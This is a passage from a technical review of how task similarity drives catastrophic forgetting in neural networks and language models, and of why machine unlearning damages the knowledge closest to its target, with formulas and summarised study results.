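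Their explanation is that the first task determines which features the network develops. A network trained only to separate deer from dogs hasn't learned to represent vehicles differently from animals, so pictures of planes activate many of the same features. Every possible second task then overlaps heavily with the first, and the less similar one causes more forgetting. A network trained on all four classes has learned to separate animals from vehicles, so training it on cats and horses mostly changes features that ships and trucks don't use. If forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity, second tasks for the first network all fall on the high-similarity side of the peak, while those for the second network can also fall on the low side.

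This explanation came after the results, so it needed a separate test. Ramasesh and colleagues returned to the two-class tasks and gave the first task a third class, "other", made up of random images from CIFAR-10 classes that belonged to neither task. This pushed the network to represent unfamiliar images differently from the two classes it was learning, and it could reduce forgetting. This is the best evidence for the explanation, because the original pairs of classes stayed the same while the network's representation of them changed. The test isn't perfect, since the extra images also expose the network to more varied features.

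They then varied similarity continuously. Starting from a network trained with an "other" class, they built the second task by blending pairs of examples from the old and new tasks:

$$x = \lambda x_B + (1-\lambda)x_A, \qquad y = \lambda y_B + (1-\lambda)y_A .$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the second task repeats the first, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is entirely new. Forgetting was worst at intermediate values. Repeating a task causes little forgetting anyway, so the informative result is that forgetting fell as $\lambda$ approached 1. But blending also changes the labels, so at $\lambda = 0.5$ the network has to give only half its confidence to the old answer on a picture that still half resembles the old one. The peak in forgetting may therefore come as much from conflicting outputs as from partly shared features.

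The CIFAR-100 tasks use unblended pictures. In one test, the network learned six broad categories, and the second task changed the animals in two of them. Among the medium mammals, possums and raccoons replaced foxes and porcupines. Among the small mammals, shrews and squirrels replaced hamsters and mice. The other four categories kept the same pictures. Of these, large carnivores (bears and leopards) showed the most forgetting, far more than devices, containers and vehicles.

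### Whether one fact will survive

An average over tasks is often not enough for a language model, because a developer may want to know before fine-tuning whether the model will retain a particular fact. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried to answer this for models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one setup, the model learned 320 associations between made-up entities and four possible labels, then 128 new ones of the same kind. In another, the old facts were true ones that the model had already learned, and fine-tuning taught it false statements about other subjects. They tracked 64 old facts in each setup.

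A fact's margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong answer, and the fact counts as forgotten once its margin drops below zero. To predict the margins, researchers nudged the weights slightly in the eight directions to which the old facts were most sensitive, replayed the training run, and recorded how much each margin changed. They used these changes to build a linear model that predicted the effect of other small nudges, with a correlation between 0.974 and 0.998 at a low learning rate.

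Five forecasts of forgetting built on this linear model nevertheless failed to meet criteria that Su and Zhang had fixed in advance. One forecast gave each fact a probability of being forgotten and narrowly missed its target, with an average error of 0.060 against a limit of 0.05. Another ranked facts by how badly the model would predict them, and its rank correlation dropped from 0.64 to 0.08 on new facts. The difficulty is that forgetting moves the weights far beyond the range in which the linear predictions had been checked. In the smallest model, Su and Zhang had checked them for weight changes up to 0.08 in size, but forgetting a typical fact took a change of about 1.4, some 18 times larger. The noise of an ordinary 40-step run alone moved the weights by about 0.77.

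They had more success with an upper limit on the risk. Let $a$ be the smallest margin during a reference run, minus a safety boundary of 0.01. Let $R$ limit how far the prediction can go wrong because a fact's sensitivity to the weights changes during training. If $R$ is less than $a$,

$$\Pr(\text{forgotten}) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-R)^2}{2\big(V + c\,(a-R)/3\big)}\right),$$

where $V$ is twice the variance that the linear model predicts for the margin and $c$ is the largest effect a single training step can have. Suppose $a = 0.5$, $V = 0.01$ and $c = 0.01$. With $R = 0.1$ the limit is about 0.0009, but with $R = 0.4$ it is 0.62, which is hardly reassuring. The formula is a theorem only for the linear approximation, so whether it holds for the real model is a matter for experiment.

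The full formula held in all 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed. None of the 1,436 facts with $R$ below $a$ was lost in any run. Above $a$, the risk of loss rose steadily with $R$, and 63% of the facts with $R$ at least 16 times $a$ were lost in at least one run. A simpler formula that ignored $R$ failed in 14 combinations. Su and Zhang noticed the importance of $R$ only after seeing part of the results, so they ran two confirmatory studies. The full formula held again in both. The simpler one failed on only three facts in these studies, which is little evidence about where failures occur.

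The full formula never failed, but it approved only 24% of the facts that survived the reference run. Much of its power seems to come from the margin, since a baseline that approved any fact with $a$ of at least 0.66 also never failed. In new tests, the baseline approved 12% of facts, against 19% for the full formula. These results are for plain gradient descent. With Adam, the responses stopped growing in proportion to the nudges after about ten steps.

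### Do opposing gradients predict forgetting?

The slope term from the earlier expansion suggests a predictor that needs less compute. Old examples whose gradients oppose that of the new data should be forgotten most. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* on five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and four question-answering benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model on the questions it had got wrong and measured forgetting on those it had got right. Among the correctly answered questions with a negative gradient inner product, they compared the most strongly opposed third with the least opposed third.

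In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the model forgot a larger share of the strongly opposed questions than of the weakly opposed ones. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 36% of the strongly opposed questions and only 0.9% of the weakly opposed ones. The gap was much smaller for the larger Llama model on medical questions, where the figures were 12.6% and 11.1%.

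These results do not show that the direction of the gradients is responsible, because the inner product also depends on their lengths. A question that the model answers with high confidence has a short gradient, so the strongly opposed group may contain many questions that the model initially answered correctly but with low confidence. Yang and colleagues did not compare their predictor with the model's initial confidence, and Su and Zhang's results suggest that this would be a hard baseline to beat.

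An intervention by Yang and colleagues gives better support. During fine-tuning, they froze every weight for which the old and new gradients had opposite signs. On MMLU, the smallest Qwen model learned 168 new questions and forgot 188 old ones during ordinary fine-tuning. With the conflicting weights frozen, it also learned 168 but forgot none. However, the method used the gradients of the same old questions that were later used to test forgetting.

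### Some examples are fragile whatever the model learns

A much larger comparison found almost no relationship between similarity and forgetting. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned the open models OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B separately on each of 85 tasks. After each run, they measured how much the loss rose on about 140,000 documents from the models' pretraining data. For OLMo-1B, they then compared this forgetting with four measures of similarity between task and document.

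| Similarity measure | Correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Shared words, weighted by rarity | −0.049 |
| Similarity of text representations | 0.021 |
| Document gradient and actual weight change | −0.003 |
| Document gradient and task gradient | 0.061 |

The third row is the most informative because it uses the weights' real displacement, so the choice of optimiser can't explain the failure. A linear prediction still leaves out curvature, which accounts for most of the damage to well-learned material in the small networks that Kwapong studied. That could explain why the gradient measures fail here.

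Jin and Ren's results may also differ from those of Yang and colleagues because the two studies covered different ranges of similarity. Yang and colleagues took their old and new questions from the same benchmark, with the same format and often the same subject, and compared only the extremes of similarity. Jin and Ren correlated forgetting with similarity over general web text and a wide mixture of tasks, where most pairs probably have little in common. A relationship that is strong among similar pairs can disappear when most pairs are dissimilar.

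Forgetting in these models was far from random, though. Jin and Ren arranged the results in a matrix $Z$, with one row per task and one column per document, and approximated it by

$$z_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} \alpha_k^{(i)}\,\beta_k^{(j)} .$$

With $r = 1$, each task has one number for how much damage it does, and each document has one for how fragile it is. The ranking of documents by damage is then the same for every task, or exactly reversed, and the similarity between a task and a document has no effect. Even this version explained more than half of the variance in forgetting. With $r = 3$, which allows forgetting to depend partly on the pairing of task and document, the figure rose to at least 69%. At that rank, it exceeded 88% for the older Pythia and MPT models but was about 65% for the newer OLMo2. What more capable models forget seems to depend more on what they are learning.

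This regularity makes it possible to predict forgetting without measuring similarity. After fine-tuning on a new task, Jin and Ren measured forgetting on just 30 documents and used results from earlier tasks to predict it on the rest. They compared this method, matrix factorisation, with a model that learns the similarity of texts from their embeddings. On familiar kinds of task, matrix factorisation's typical prediction error was 25% lower than the embedding model's for MPT, 4% lower for OLMo-7B and barely lower for OLMo-1B. For the instruction-tuned OLMo-7B, they predicted which correct answers would become wrong. Matrix factorisation achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale to 100, of 58.2, compared with 55.5 for the embedding model and 6.4 for random guessing. Its small advantage over the embedding model disappeared on unfamiliar kinds of task.

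During fine-tuning, replaying the documents predicted to be most at risk of being forgotten generally reduced forgetting more than replaying random documents did. Choosing documents by their gradient inner product with the new task was no better than choosing them at random.

### How correcting one error can cause another

In an earlier study, *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) corrected a FLAN-T5 model's answer to a question about evaluation research. The model then gave a wrong answer when asked whether two questions about losing weight were duplicates, although a human reader would see nothing in common between the two problems.

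The raw scores for possible first words explain the error. On the corrected question, the score for "not" fell by 3.38 and the score for "duplicates" by 3.78, with no visible effect because neither word was a plausible answer there. A small part of this shift carried over to the weight-loss problem, where "duplicates" had scored −2.23 and "not" −2.30. There, "duplicates" fell by 0.40 and "not" by 0.26. This small interference reversed their order because the original margin was only 0.07.

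Jin and Ren then tried to forecast such errors for three models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters. They corrected one mistake at a time and checked a sample of 3,600 examples from 36 earlier tasks. The baseline ignored the current correction and predicted that the model would forget examples that earlier corrections had often damaged. One forecast used the similarity of the model's frozen last-layer features. Another used an encoder trained on records of past forgetting, so that the inner product of two examples' representations would predict damage. It also accounted for how often each example had been forgotten. The table gives their F1 scores.

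| Model | Weights trained | Past frequency | Frozen features | Trained representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART0 | Last layer | 63.0 | 69.6 | 79.3 |
| BART0 | All | 55.8 | 43.3 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5 Large | Last layer | 60.0 | 68.4 | 67.8 |
| FLAN-T5 Large | LoRA | 43.9 | 19.5 | 48.7 |
| FLAN-T5 Large | All | 48.4 | 12.7 | 51.5 |
| FLAN-T5 3B | Last layer | 63.6 | 59.0 | 65.9 |
| FLAN-T5 3B | LoRA | 41.4 | 17.5 | 43.0 |

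Frozen features worked fairly well when training changed only the last layer, which is the case the frozen-feature formula is designed for. When training changed deeper layers, frozen features always did worse than past frequency. Trained representations always beat past frequency, but by less than five points in the FLAN-T5 models with LoRA or full fine-tuning. On new kinds of task, the score for BART0 was 50.1 with trained representations, 46.2 with past frequency alone, and 34.9 with trained representations that didn't include the frequency information.

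Even a modestly accurate forecast of which examples a model will forget can help a developer choose what to replay. When Jin and Ren corrected many errors in BART0 one after another, accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by 9.3%. Replaying random examples reduced the drop to 5.8%, and replaying the examples that had been forgotten most often in the past reduced it to 4.6%. Using trained representations to predict which examples to replay reduced it to 1.6%.

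### Why some experiments find no peak, or no effect

Several experiments show no peak in forgetting or error at intermediate similarity. Cao and colleagues also varied how many classes a later task shared with the first one, and forgetting rose steadily as that number fell. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (2026), Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues trained a small student network on a teacher whose weights drifted gradually. The further the teacher drifted, the higher the student's final error over the whole sequence.

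Graham's master's thesis, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), found no significant independent effect of similarity on forgetting. An agent learned by trial and error to cross a network of paths in as few steps as possible, then trained on an altered version and returned to the original. Graham ran 100 trials at each of three levels of complexity, with ten degrees of alteration. Forgetting varied widely, sometimes by thousands of steps, and showed no consistent relationship with similarity. Graham suggests that similarity and complexity act together, but gives no test statistic for this or for the lack of an independent effect.

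This is weak evidence against an effect in neural networks. The agent stored a separate value for each position and move in a table, so it had no shared features through which learning in one place could disturb what it had learned in another. Graham's measure of similarity also included the areas and positions of regions on the map, although only the connections between paths mattered to the agent. The alterations covered a narrow range, and few pairs were very similar or very different.

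The measure of forgetting is a bigger problem. Graham took the absolute difference in path length before and after the second task, which counts an improvement as forgetting. The agent also chose its moves partly at random during the tests. The thesis's settings imply that, 20 steps from the goal, even an agent with perfectly learned values would be only about 1.3 times as likely to step forward as to step back. Path lengths would therefore vary widely even if the agent had forgotten nothing, and the absolute difference would count all of this variation as forgetting.

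Studies of neural networks can also disagree because they measure similarity differently. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) estimates similarity from how well a network trained on one task performs on another without further training. In Hiratani's linear model, this transfer reveals the feature correlation if both tasks require the same outputs. If the outputs differ, transfer can be misleading because zero transfer can occur with either complete retention of task A or none.

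Korte and colleagues add that similarity depends on where the researcher sets the boundaries between tasks. They divided the same drifting sequence into more or fewer tasks while keeping total training fixed. With finer divisions, the student did better on parts of the sequence that resembled the final task, including some very early ones, and worse on the rest. Reversing the task order reversed this pattern. The measured similarity of two tasks therefore depends on the data, the chosen boundaries and the network's history.

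An example's difficulty also affects whether a network forgets it. An example with a small margin can fail after a slight disturbance, while a well-learned one may survive a large disturbance from a closely related task. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also finds that limited capacity sets a minimum amount of forgetting, even with replay of the pretraining data, and that the outcome depends on the optimisation method when capacity is sufficient. An experiment that varies task similarity without controlling for these factors can easily miss or exaggerate the effect of similarity.

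Measured forgetting also depends on when the model is tested. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model's score on a financial task dropped to zero after it learned science questions, then recovered to 62% after the next task. The model had presumably kept its financial knowledge but changed how it responded, so testing it only after the science questions would have made that knowledge appear lost.

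### People and networks

Comparisons with people mostly concern the order of training. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (Flesch, Nagy and colleagues, 2022) starts from the finding that people can learn several tasks one after another with little interference but do worse when the tasks are mixed, while standard deep networks show the opposite pattern. Flesch and colleagues added two mechanisms to gradient descent. The first makes the units that indicate the current task respond sluggishly, so some of the previous task's signal carries over. The second is a learning rule that strengthens the connections between these units and the hidden units that matter for the task.

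With the sluggish units, the network had difficulty with mixed training, as people do. The extra learning rule gave the two tasks orthogonal representations, and the network then learned them in sequence without forgetting, as the linear theory would predict. Because the comparison varies the training order, it doesn't show whether people and networks respond to similarity in the same way. Antony and colleagues tested similarity more directly in word-pair experiments and found that closely related material mostly helped people remember.

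## Why removal harms the knowledge closest to its target

Unlearning usually trains a model to give different outputs for inputs it already handles well. To make a model stop explaining how to grow anthrax, a developer trains it on text about bacteria, cultures and laboratory equipment. Questions about yeast depend on many of the same features, but their answers should not change. This is a case of high feature similarity and low readout similarity, the most damaging combination in Hiratani's linear model.

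### Applying the retention formula to unlearning

Here, task A is the retained knowledge and task B is the removal procedure. The feature correlation $\rho_a$ measures how much the two tasks share features, and the readout correlation $\rho_b$ measures how closely the outputs required during removal agree with those required for the retained knowledge. Hiratani's formula for forgetting, $F = \rho_a^2(\rho_a^2 - 2\rho_a\rho_b + 1)$, gives the first two rows below. The last two rows extend the same reasoning to other removal targets.

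| Outputs required during removal | Forgetting at half overlap ($\rho_a = 0.5$) | Forgetting at full overlap ($\rho_a = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before ($\rho_b = 1$) | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Unrelated to before ($\rho_b = 0$) | 0.3125 | 2 |
| Always zero | 0.0625 | 1 |
| Opposite of before ($\rho_b = -1$) | 0.5625 | 4 |

The zero target resembles random labelling. It causes forgetting of $\rho_a^4$, because the old response to B's inputs has size $\rho_a$ and removing it changes A's outputs by $\rho_a$ times that amount, or $\rho_a^2$. The opposite target is closer to gradient ascent.

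Only the values in the first row fall as overlap becomes complete. Collateral damage should therefore usually grow with feature overlap rather than peak at an intermediate level. This is an inference, since Hiratani did not study unlearning. The formula gives an intermediate peak only when the readout correlation is above about 0.94, and an unlearning procedure that kept the outputs so similar would remove very little.

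The analogy has several weak points. Hiratani's student is linear and trains until it fits task B, whereas developers usually stop unlearning early, and gradient ascent has no solution to converge to. Hiratani also considers only non-negative correlations, so the last row goes beyond the cases in the paper. The formula averages over a whole task, while the practical question is usually which examples are harmed.

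Non-linear networks are a more serious problem for the inference. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, where each task had its own readout, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate feature similarity. Hiratani's model is a closer match for unlearning, because unlearning usually changes answers that pass through the same output units as the retained ones. But the inference may still fail in non-linear networks.

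*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) varied the overlap of two tasks' features separately from the alignment of their contributions, meaning how similarly the tasks use those features. At full overlap, forgetting was 0.21 with perfect alignment and, as expected, higher with zero alignment, the most conflicting case, at 0.33. But it was highest, at 0.36, when alignment was about 0.5 and the features carried almost no information about the new task.

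Evidence from language models fits the predicted trend. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology on Llama3-8B-Instruct. They took 584 topics from the biology part of the WMDP benchmark, retrieved up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each, and generated about 353,000 multiple-choice questions at varying distances from the targets. For all eight methods, accuracy fell most near the target and less further away, though two methods still caused large losses at great distances. The curves of accuracy against distance were nearly identical when they repeated the test on three other base models.

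This result doesn't test Hiratani's variables directly. Rinberg and colleagues measured similarity with a separate text-embedding model, so the model being changed may use different features for two articles with similar embeddings. Performance also fell far more on the original WMDP questions than on questions about closely related topics, which suggests that the methods suppressed particular wordings as well as shared concepts.

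### Gradient ascent on one example

Dolgova and Stich derive how removal affects individual retained examples, relative to the retraining reference. They begin with ordinary linear regression on $n$ examples, using fewer than $n$ weights, and remove one example with features $x_f$. The training targets contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, so the original model has a small error $e_f$ on that example.

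Each step of gradient ascent multiplies the error on $x_f$ by $\kappa = 1 + 2\eta\|x_f\|^2$. The same step changes the output on a retained example $x_q$ by $2\eta\langle x_q, x_f\rangle$ times the current error on $x_f$. After $T$ steps, the output on $x_q$ has changed by

$$\langle x_q, x_f\rangle\,\frac{\kappa^T - 1}{\|x_f\|^2}\; e_f .$$

Squaring this change and averaging over the noise gives the expected excess loss on $x_q$, compared with a model retrained without $x_f$:

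$$\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2\, c\,\sigma^2 + O_p(1/n), \qquad c = \frac{(\kappa^T - 1)^2}{\|x_f\|^4} .$$

The last term of the excess loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Retraining changes the expected loss on $x_q$ by even less, on the order of $1/n^2$, so with many examples almost all of the excess is collateral damage.

The constant $c$ is the same for every retained example, so the overlap alone determines how the damage is distributed. If all the feature vectors have length 1, the overlap is the cosine between them. For cosines of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the squared overlaps are 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, and the damage is in the ratio 81:25:1. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, ten steps of ascent raise the expected loss on these examples by about 0.21, 0.06 and 0.003. After twenty steps the increases are 2.7, 0.82 and 0.03, which are about thirteen times as large but in the same ratio.

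This rule also held in the earlier two-weight example with a fixed target, where forgetting was $\cos^2\theta$. The change that gradient ascent forces on $x_f$ does not depend on how close any retained example is, so nothing offsets the growing overlap.

The damage comes from curvature. Because the original model minimises the total loss, the forget and retain gradients cancel at the start, and an extremely small ascent step lowers the total retain loss. But the error on $x_f$ grows with each step, and the squared term soon dominates. The overlap is also squared, so removal harms an example with a cosine of −0.9 as much as one with a cosine of 0.9.

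### Random labels and the span of the forget set

For random labelling, Dolgova and Stich use logistic regression with two classes and at least as many weights as examples. The model converts a raw score, or logit, into a probability, and a logit of 0 means a probability of one half. The random-label training does not use the retained examples.

The weights can then move only in directions that the forget examples span. The effect on a retained example therefore depends on its projection onto that span, which is the combination of forget examples closest to it. Let $X_F$ hold the forget examples as rows. The coefficients of this combination are

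$$\alpha_q = (X_F X_F^\top)^{-1} X_F\, x_q .$$

Without weight decay, the difference between the unlearned and retrained logits on $x_q$ is

$$\alpha_q^\top \Delta z_F ,$$

where $\Delta z_F$ lists the changes in the forget examples' own logits. Weight decay adds a second term that shrinks the original logit. In this setting the original and retrained models agree exactly on every retained training example, so the whole difference is collateral damage.

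Suppose the forget set contains two examples with features $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, and a retained example has features $(0.6, 0.3, 0.74)$, so its coefficients are 0.6 and 0.3. If all three examples start with a logit of 4 and random labelling lowers the logits of both forget examples to 0, the retained example's logit falls by $0.6 \cdot 4 + 0.3 \cdot 4 = 3.6$. The probability of its correct class drops from 0.98 to 0.60, although the procedure never used the retained example.

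If the second forget example had belonged to the other class, its logit would have risen from −4 to 0. The two effects would then partly cancel, and the retained example would keep a probability of 0.94. An example with a large projection can be damaged, but the size and direction of the effect depend on how the forget logits change. The same coefficients control the random variation between runs, so examples close to the forget set can also have less predictable outcomes.

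Running random labelling for longer does not bring the model closer to a retrained one. With weight decay and suitable step sizes, the weights converge to zero, so every input receives a logit of 0 and the model loses the knowledge it was meant to keep along with the target.

Dolgova and Stich checked both formulas on synthetic data, averaging 100 runs for each. The gap to retraining grew with alignment to the deleted example under both gradient ascent and random labelling.

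### What fine-tuning on retained data restores

The obvious remedy is to train on the retained examples at the same time. Dolgova and Stich show that, in the same logistic model, using the full retain set and letting weight decay approach zero restores the retrained model's logits on every retained training example. New inputs can still differ. If such an input is a combination of retained and forget examples,

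$$x_q = X_R^\top v_R + X_F^\top v_F ,$$

then its logit after unlearning is

$$\langle\theta_{\text{retrain}}, x_q\rangle - \langle\theta_{\text{retrain}}, X_F^\top v_F\rangle .$$

The model loses the part of the answer that comes through the forget examples.

A model with two weights shows how this happens. Let the only retained example be $(1, 0)$ with a logit of 4, and the forget example be $(0.8, 0.6)$. Retraining on the retained example gives the weights $(4, 0)$. Unlearning has to keep the logit of 4 on the first example and produce 0 on the second, which requires the weights $(4, -5.33)$. A new input halfway between the two examples, $(0.9, 0.3)$, gets a logit of 3.6 from the retrained model but only 2 from the unlearned one, so its probability of the correct class falls from 0.97 to 0.88.

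Accuracy on the retained training data would not reveal this damage. The retained example doesn't constrain the second weight, so it can't keep the output for the new input from changing. If the forget example were closer to the retained one, the second weight would have to change more. At $(0.96, 0.28)$, it would have to be −13.7, just as the earlier joint solutions needed longer weight vectors when similar inputs had different targets.

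The retrained model also gives the forget example a logit of 3.2, or a probability of 0.96, because that example resembles the retained one. Random labelling pushes the probability to 0.5. Dolgova and Stich therefore attribute the problem to the training target for the forget set, and they later replace random labels with predictions from a small model trained on retained neighbours.

When a network's loss has several local minima, fine-tuning may not even restore the retained training examples. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) constructs a classification problem with 14 examples, four of which are identical positive ones, and the task is to remove two of these four. A model retrained without them keeps the original decision boundary and classifies 11 of the remaining 12 examples correctly.

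When training combines descent on the retained examples with ascent on the forgotten ones, the two forgotten positives cancel out the two retained positives because their gradients are identical. The best boundary for the other ten examples puts both retained positives on the wrong side, so the model classifies 10 of the 12 retained examples correctly. Later fine-tuning on the retained data cannot move the model out of this local minimum.

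Protecting close neighbours during removal can also weaken the removal. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* proposes a two-stage method whose first stage constrains the loss only on retained examples far from the target. When the researchers added adjacent examples to that constraint while removing a CIFAR-100 subclass, training accuracy on the forget set rose to 7.13%, yet test accuracy on the adjacent classes still dropped to 72.75%. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing training stability. It finds that forgetting updates damage retained performance when forget and retain data are strongly coupled, whereas weak coupling leaves update directions that remove the target without this damage.

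### The MNIST illustration

Dolgova and Stich tested whether the same pattern appears in a trained network by deleting the digit 9 from MNIST. They applied 120 steps of gradient ascent or 300 steps of random labelling without retained data, and repeated each procedure ten times. They compared accuracy on the digits 0 to 8 with that of a model retrained without 9s.

With both methods, a straight line fitted to the nine remaining digits had the predicted slope: digits closer to 9 in the network's representation tended to lose more accuracy relative to retraining. This check is useful because it uses the retraining reference and a network that learned its own features. But it has only nine points per method and one deleted class, and the network may lose some digits more easily than others regardless of their distance from 9.

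### Harmless change and collateral damage

Retraining a model without the forget set can also change its answers on similar data. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much individual training images matter by training 2,000 ImageNet classifiers, each on a random 70% of the data. For every training image, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

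They found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the accuracy on a test image of the same class by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. The two images usually looked alike. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended strongly on only one training image. Deleting that training image should lower accuracy on the paired test image. An unlearning method that preserved that accuracy would have failed to remove the training image's influence.

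The right behaviour on the forget set depends on what the developer deletes. If the forget set is a random sample, a model retrained without it should perform about as well on it as on test data, because it has seen neither. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that with 1,000 randomly chosen examples, the chance of a difference above five percentage points is at most 1.3%. If a classifier is accurate, pushing its accuracy on such a set towards zero therefore makes it less like the retrained model.

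A model retrained without a class still makes patterned errors on images of that class. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) found that a CIFAR-10 classifier retrained without automobiles mostly labels them as trucks. They then trained a simple test to separate trucks from the other retained classes by the model's truck score. With the retrained models, 90% of automobile photographs fell on the truck side, compared with 35% after unlearning by random labelling and 17% after gradient ascent. When the digit 8 was deleted from MNIST, 75% of 8s scored like a 3 with retraining, 46% with random labelling and 19% with gradient ascent. A model that spreads its answers evenly or avoids the nearest class therefore behaves differently from one that never saw the deleted class, even though it may look as if it has forgotten.

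Dolgova and Stich's experiment with CIFAR-100 couch photographs separates the two kinds of change. They deleted either half or 90% of the couch training images and compared gradient ascent with retraining. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Couch images deleted | Model | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Retrained | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 | 72.1 |
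| 50% | Gradient ascent | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 | 69.6 |
| 90% | Retrained | 98.8 | 17.2 | 17.8 | 71.7 |
| 90% | Gradient ascent | 32.4 | 24.8 | 16.0 | 66.2 |

After 90% deletion, neither the retrained model nor the gradient ascent model recognises many new couches. The retrained model recognises 17.8% of them, 1.8 points more than gradient ascent. Only those 1.8 points are collateral damage, and the rest of gradient ascent's poor result comes from having so few couch images left. On the retained couches, the whole 66-point gap is collateral damage. With half the images deleted, gradient ascent forgets too little about the deleted couches, where its accuracy is 21 points above the retrained model's, and too much about the retained ones, where it is 33 points below. Accuracy on all test images differs by only 2.5 points, so that measure misses most of the problem.

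*RippleBench* uses the original model as its baseline, so some of the losses it records near hazardous biology might also have occurred with retraining. Rinberg and colleagues themselves argue that some spillover is unavoidable, because a model can reconstruct a removed capability from harmless pieces of knowledge.

Closeness to the target can't distinguish harmless change from damage either. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derive both changes for linear regression with a small weight penalty. They study gradient difference, which minimises the retain loss minus $\rho$ times the forget loss. For one deleted example, let $e$ be the original model's error on it. Let $a$ measure the overlap between that example and another input, and $s$ the overlap of the deleted example with itself. Both measures give less weight to directions that the retained data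 already determine well. The output on the other input then changes as follows:

$$\text{retraining: } a\,e, \qquad \text{further change from unlearning: } \frac{\rho\,a\,(1+s)\,e}{1-\rho s} .$$

Both changes are proportional to the overlap $a$. If $a = 0.4$, $s = 0.5$ and $e = 0.2$, retraining changes the output by 0.08. Unlearning adds a further 0.08 with $\rho = 0.5$, 0.24 with $\rho = 1$ and 2.16 with $\rho = 1.8$. This further change grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 2. In this case unlearning moves the output in the right direction but overshoots by an amount that depends on the strength of the removal term.

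Zhao and colleagues tested an approximate version on small MNIST networks and on classifiers with frozen CIFAR-10 features. For three methods with a retain term, the predicted and actual gaps on retained examples had average correlations between 0.72 and 0.97, as long as the unlearned model stayed very close to the retrained one. For pure gradient ascent, which moved the model much further from the retrained one, the correlations were between −0.11 and 0.29. In a billion-parameter language model, a cruder version computed before unlearning ranked the most disturbed retained examples moderately well, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49.

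Unlearning can also move a model in the opposite direction from retraining. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show this in a logistic model where separate groups of examples depend on separate weights. Suppose 95 of 1,000 training examples rely on one weight, and a developer deletes 100 examples, including five of those 95. The group's share of the data rises from 9.5% to 10%, so retraining makes the weight slightly larger. Combined descent and ascent makes it smaller, because five of the forget examples rely on it. With a weight penalty of 0.01, their formulas give 1.71 for the original weight, 1.75 after retraining and 1.33 after unlearning. Doing nothing would have been better, since the unlearned weight is about thirteen times further from the retrained value than the original was.

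*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in trained networks. It measures the cosine between the direction in which unlearning changes a model and the direction in which retraining changes it. For SCRUB, a widely used unlearning method, the cosine was 0.93 on forget examples but −0.28 on retained ones. The cosine on retained examples was also negative for two of the six other methods. A separately retrained model scored only 0.54 on retained examples, so chance differences between training runs explain part of the mismatch, but not the negative cosines.

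## How far measured overlap predicts and causes collateral damage

When gradient ascent removes one example from a linear regression, the damage to each retained example is proportional to its squared overlap with the deleted one. Researchers have no such formula for a large network, but they can measure how close the forget and retain data lie inside the model and check whether closer data suffer more damage. Most of the evidence is therefore correlational, though one experiment from 2026 changed the overlap directly.

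### Ways to measure overlap

Cosine similarity to the average vector of the forget set gives each retained example its own score and stays close to the frozen-feature formula. But the activations in a layer often share a large component, which raises every cosine. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once their average is subtracted. Averaging the forget set can also hide a close match. If the forget set covers two topics with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), a retained example at (1, 0) matches the first topic exactly but scores only 0.71.

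The Variance Entanglement Score (VES) compares two whole sets. It divides the spread within the sets by the separation between their averages:

$$\mathrm{VES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{i\in D_r}\|\phi_i-\mu_r\|^2 + \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{j\in D_f}\|\phi_j-\mu_f\|^2}{\frac12\left(\|\mu_r-\mu\|^2+\|\mu_f-\mu\|^2\right)} .$$

Here $\phi_i$ is an example's representation, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_f$ are the average representations of the retain and forget sets, and $\mu$ is the average over all the data. A higher score means more entanglement. The score measures separation using only these averages, so it can be badly wrong for sets with unusual shapes. If the retained examples lie at −1 and 1 on a line and the forget examples at −5 and 5, both averages are zero and the score is infinite, although the two sets are well apart.

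Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) would notice this difference. It uses a similarity function $k$ that equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance, typically $k(a,b)=\exp(-\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. With $x, x'$ drawn from the retain set and $y, y'$ from the forget set,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)] .$$

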